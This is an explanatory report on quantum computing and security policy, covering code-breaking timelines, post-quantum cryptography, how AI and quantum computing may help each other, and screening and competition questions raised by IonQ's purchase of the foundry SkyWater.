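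A public code-breaking machine before 2030 would therefore be surprising, but one in the early or middle 2030s is quite possible. Ferrazzini's estimate of around 2035 still looks reasonable. A secret government programme could be ahead of the public ones, though it would face the same engineering problems.

Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a milestone that could give some warning. A quantum computer would first break a much weaker 512-bit version of Diffie–Hellman, which in their design takes 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already break this version, so the result would reveal no new secrets, but it would test every part of the RSA attack.

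If a code-breaking quantum computer is ten years away, a start-up that raises money today could plausibly help to build it. That makes investment screening relevant now, but the start-up also needs money now. Screening can at best delay a rival, and it can't protect encrypted messages that the rival has already copied. A faster switch to post-quantum cryptography would protect new messages, whoever builds the computer first.

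### Could an AI laboratory find a quantum attack?

Post-quantum systems rely on mathematical problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. Many of these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The American standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both use lattices with extra structure to improve efficiency.

Pappalardo and colleagues argue that people can trust these systems only if researchers have looked hard for quantum attacks on them, as they have with RSA. That search is mathematical and doesn't require a quantum computer, so an AI laboratory without one could in principle join it.

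The chance of a new attack is a poor reason to delay the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because organisations that wait stay exposed to Shor's algorithm, a much better understood threat. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend starting the switch immediately and using hybrid schemes during the transition. These usually combine an old system with a post-quantum one, so an attacker must break both.

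If an AI laboratory's model found a quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography, carrying it out would still require a large quantum computer, but the owner of one could then break more kinds of cryptography. A government that looks for quantum capability only among companies that build qubits could miss the laboratory, and an investor with access to the laboratory's unpublished results might learn of the attack months before anyone could defend against it.

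Current screening laws would cover such a laboratory unevenly. The American quantum controls apply mainly to hardware, so an AI developer would come under CFIUS's rules on minority stakes for some other reason, if at all. From 2028, EU screening will cover any know-how related to quantum computing, which could plausibly include a secret algorithm. Screening would still be of limited use if AI models in several countries could make the same discovery independently.

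AI can also help check existing attacks. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents helped write computer-checkable proofs of the algorithm for RSA-2048 and a common elliptic curve. Such proofs can confirm the number of logical operations, but they leave out hardware errors, so they cannot show how many physical qubits an attacker needs.

### Would a quantum computer speed up AI?

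Quantum companies often mention machine learning as a future use, and some of the mathematics is encouraging. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm, called HHL, for solving large systems of linear equations, which are common in machine learning. It can represent a list of a billion numbers with thirty qubits, and under the right conditions it needs exponentially fewer steps than ordinary methods.

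But the numbers must first be loaded into the qubits, and loading a billion arbitrary numbers takes roughly a billion steps unless the computer has a special quantum memory that nobody has built at a useful size. This would take about 17 minutes at one step per microsecond, or more than eleven days at one per millisecond, the cycle time that Cain and colleagues assume for atoms. An ordinary computer can read the same list in about a second. Getting the answer out is also slow, because each measurement reveals only a little of it. HHL is therefore most promising when a short formula generates the data and the user wants a single summary figure, which is almost the opposite of training a language model on trillions of words.

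Some of the claimed gains have also disappeared. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any ordinary method known at the time. Two years later Ewin Tang, then a student, removed the exponential advantage by finding an ordinary algorithm that used a similarly convenient way to sample the data. Researchers soon did the same for several other quantum machine-learning algorithms. HHL itself still appears to have an advantage on some equations.

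Experiments remain tiny. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase had run HHL and an optimisation algorithm on error-corrected qubits. The largest optimisation trial used 12 logical qubits, few enough for an ordinary laptop to simulate easily.

Researchers have also used ordinary computers to challenge broader claims of quantum advantage. In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit calculation had met the criteria for doing something beyond ordinary computers. The calculation drew samples from a complicated probability distribution, a task with no obvious commercial use. The qubits in the first such calculation sat in a line, and researchers soon used this to compute the exact probabilities of all its samples, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*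 (2026). Calculations with other layouts may be harder to reproduce.

Chemistry is a better prospect. Proctor and colleagues estimate that a useful calculation on FeMoco, part of an enzyme that bacteria use to make fertiliser from air, needs about 340 million operations, compared with 250 million to break RSA-2048. This similarity creates a difficulty for governments, because a company that builds a quantum computer for chemists will have a machine nearly able to break codes. Such a computer might also help AI indirectly by producing accurate data on molecules like FeMoco for a model to learn from.

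### How AI helps to build quantum computers

AI is already useful in quantum laboratories. During error correction, a quantum computer produces a stream of warning signals, and a program called a decoder infers which errors caused them. If the decoder falls behind, the calculation has to wait.

Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks to do this, one of them a transformer, the design behind most language models. The networks were trained only on a simulation of Helios, yet they worked on data from the real machine. With the largest code, one network failed three times in 29,000 runs, the same as the best conventional decoder, and the other failed five times. With the middle-sized code, the networks made roughly twice as many errors as that decoder. They were fast enough to keep up with the machine, but so was another conventional decoder that made fewer errors than they did on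 the middle-sized code. Neural networks are therefore a practical option for Helios, but its engineers don't need them.

AI can also help with calibration. Control signals drift as the equipment warms or ages, and engineers normally stop the computer to readjust them. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, published in Nature in 2026, describes a program that learns from the errors the machine detects and adjusts the signals while the computer runs. This could be valuable for a code-breaking attack that takes days.

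The two industries also increasingly use the same hardware. In December 2026 Quantinuum announced an error-corrected calculation on Helios in which Nvidia processors did the decoding in real time (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). Export restrictions on advanced AI chips may therefore slow some foreign quantum projects too, although a small quantum computer needs far fewer of these chips than an AI data centre.

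For now, AI seems likely to help quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI. An AI company's models and expertise might help a state quite a lot in building a quantum computer, but a state that wants better AI would gain little from buying a quantum-computer maker beyond its staff and any AI software they have written.

### IonQ's purchase of SkyWater

Many quantum companies depend on the same few factories. Vidal Bustamante and Burke report that American quantum firms have limited access to commercial chip foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. University and government facilities can make prototypes but lack the capacity for steady production. The largest commercial factories are set up for mature products, and their operators dislike frequent changes.

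IonQ agreed to buy SkyWater, an American foundry that takes quantum work, for $1.8 billion. Several of IonQ's competitors have contracts with SkyWater. As its owner, IonQ could give its own chips priority, charge competitors more or learn about their designs, since a foundry has to see a chip's layout to make it. A hostile foreign owner could do the same, though IonQ's motive would presumably be profit.

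The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, cleared the deal without conditions at the end of July 2026. According to Scott (2026), in *FTC Clears IonQ*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wanted IonQ to guarantee fair access for rival quantum companies. Commissioner Mark Meador did not think the merger would meaningfully reduce competition. They could not agree on an order, and Ferguson concluded that the "next-best option is to get out of the way".

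Both had a reasonable case. Ferguson's condition would have protected companies that cannot easily switch foundries, because a new one may need many months to reproduce a delicate manufacturing process. But IonQ has good reason to keep SkyWater's paying customers, and its money may pay for equipment that they can use too. Vidal Bustamante and Burke consider such purchases costly for quantum companies, which buy suppliers when the market does not provide reliable ones and then have less to spend on research.

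CFIUS had no say in whether IonQ could buy SkyWater, because IonQ is an American company. The FTC could examine the purchase, but under competition law it would judge whether the merger may substantially reduce competition, not whether the armed forces or allied laboratories will get the chips they need. A domestic takeover can therefore create a shortage that officials would try to prevent if the buyer were Japanese.

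Britain's NSI Act avoids this gap because it also covers domestic buyers. A minister could require a British company that bought an important foundry to keep supplying others, much as the order on dilution refrigerators protects supplies to government projects. The minister would still need to find a risk to national security, and harm to a few commercial rivals might not be enough.

The purchase also makes later foreign investments in IonQ more sensitive. Previously, an observer at IonQ's board meetings could learn about one company's plans. If the board also oversees SkyWater, the observer might learn which competitors are ordering chips, how many and when. CFIUS could review a foreign investment that came with an observer seat, even though it could not review the SkyWater purchase.
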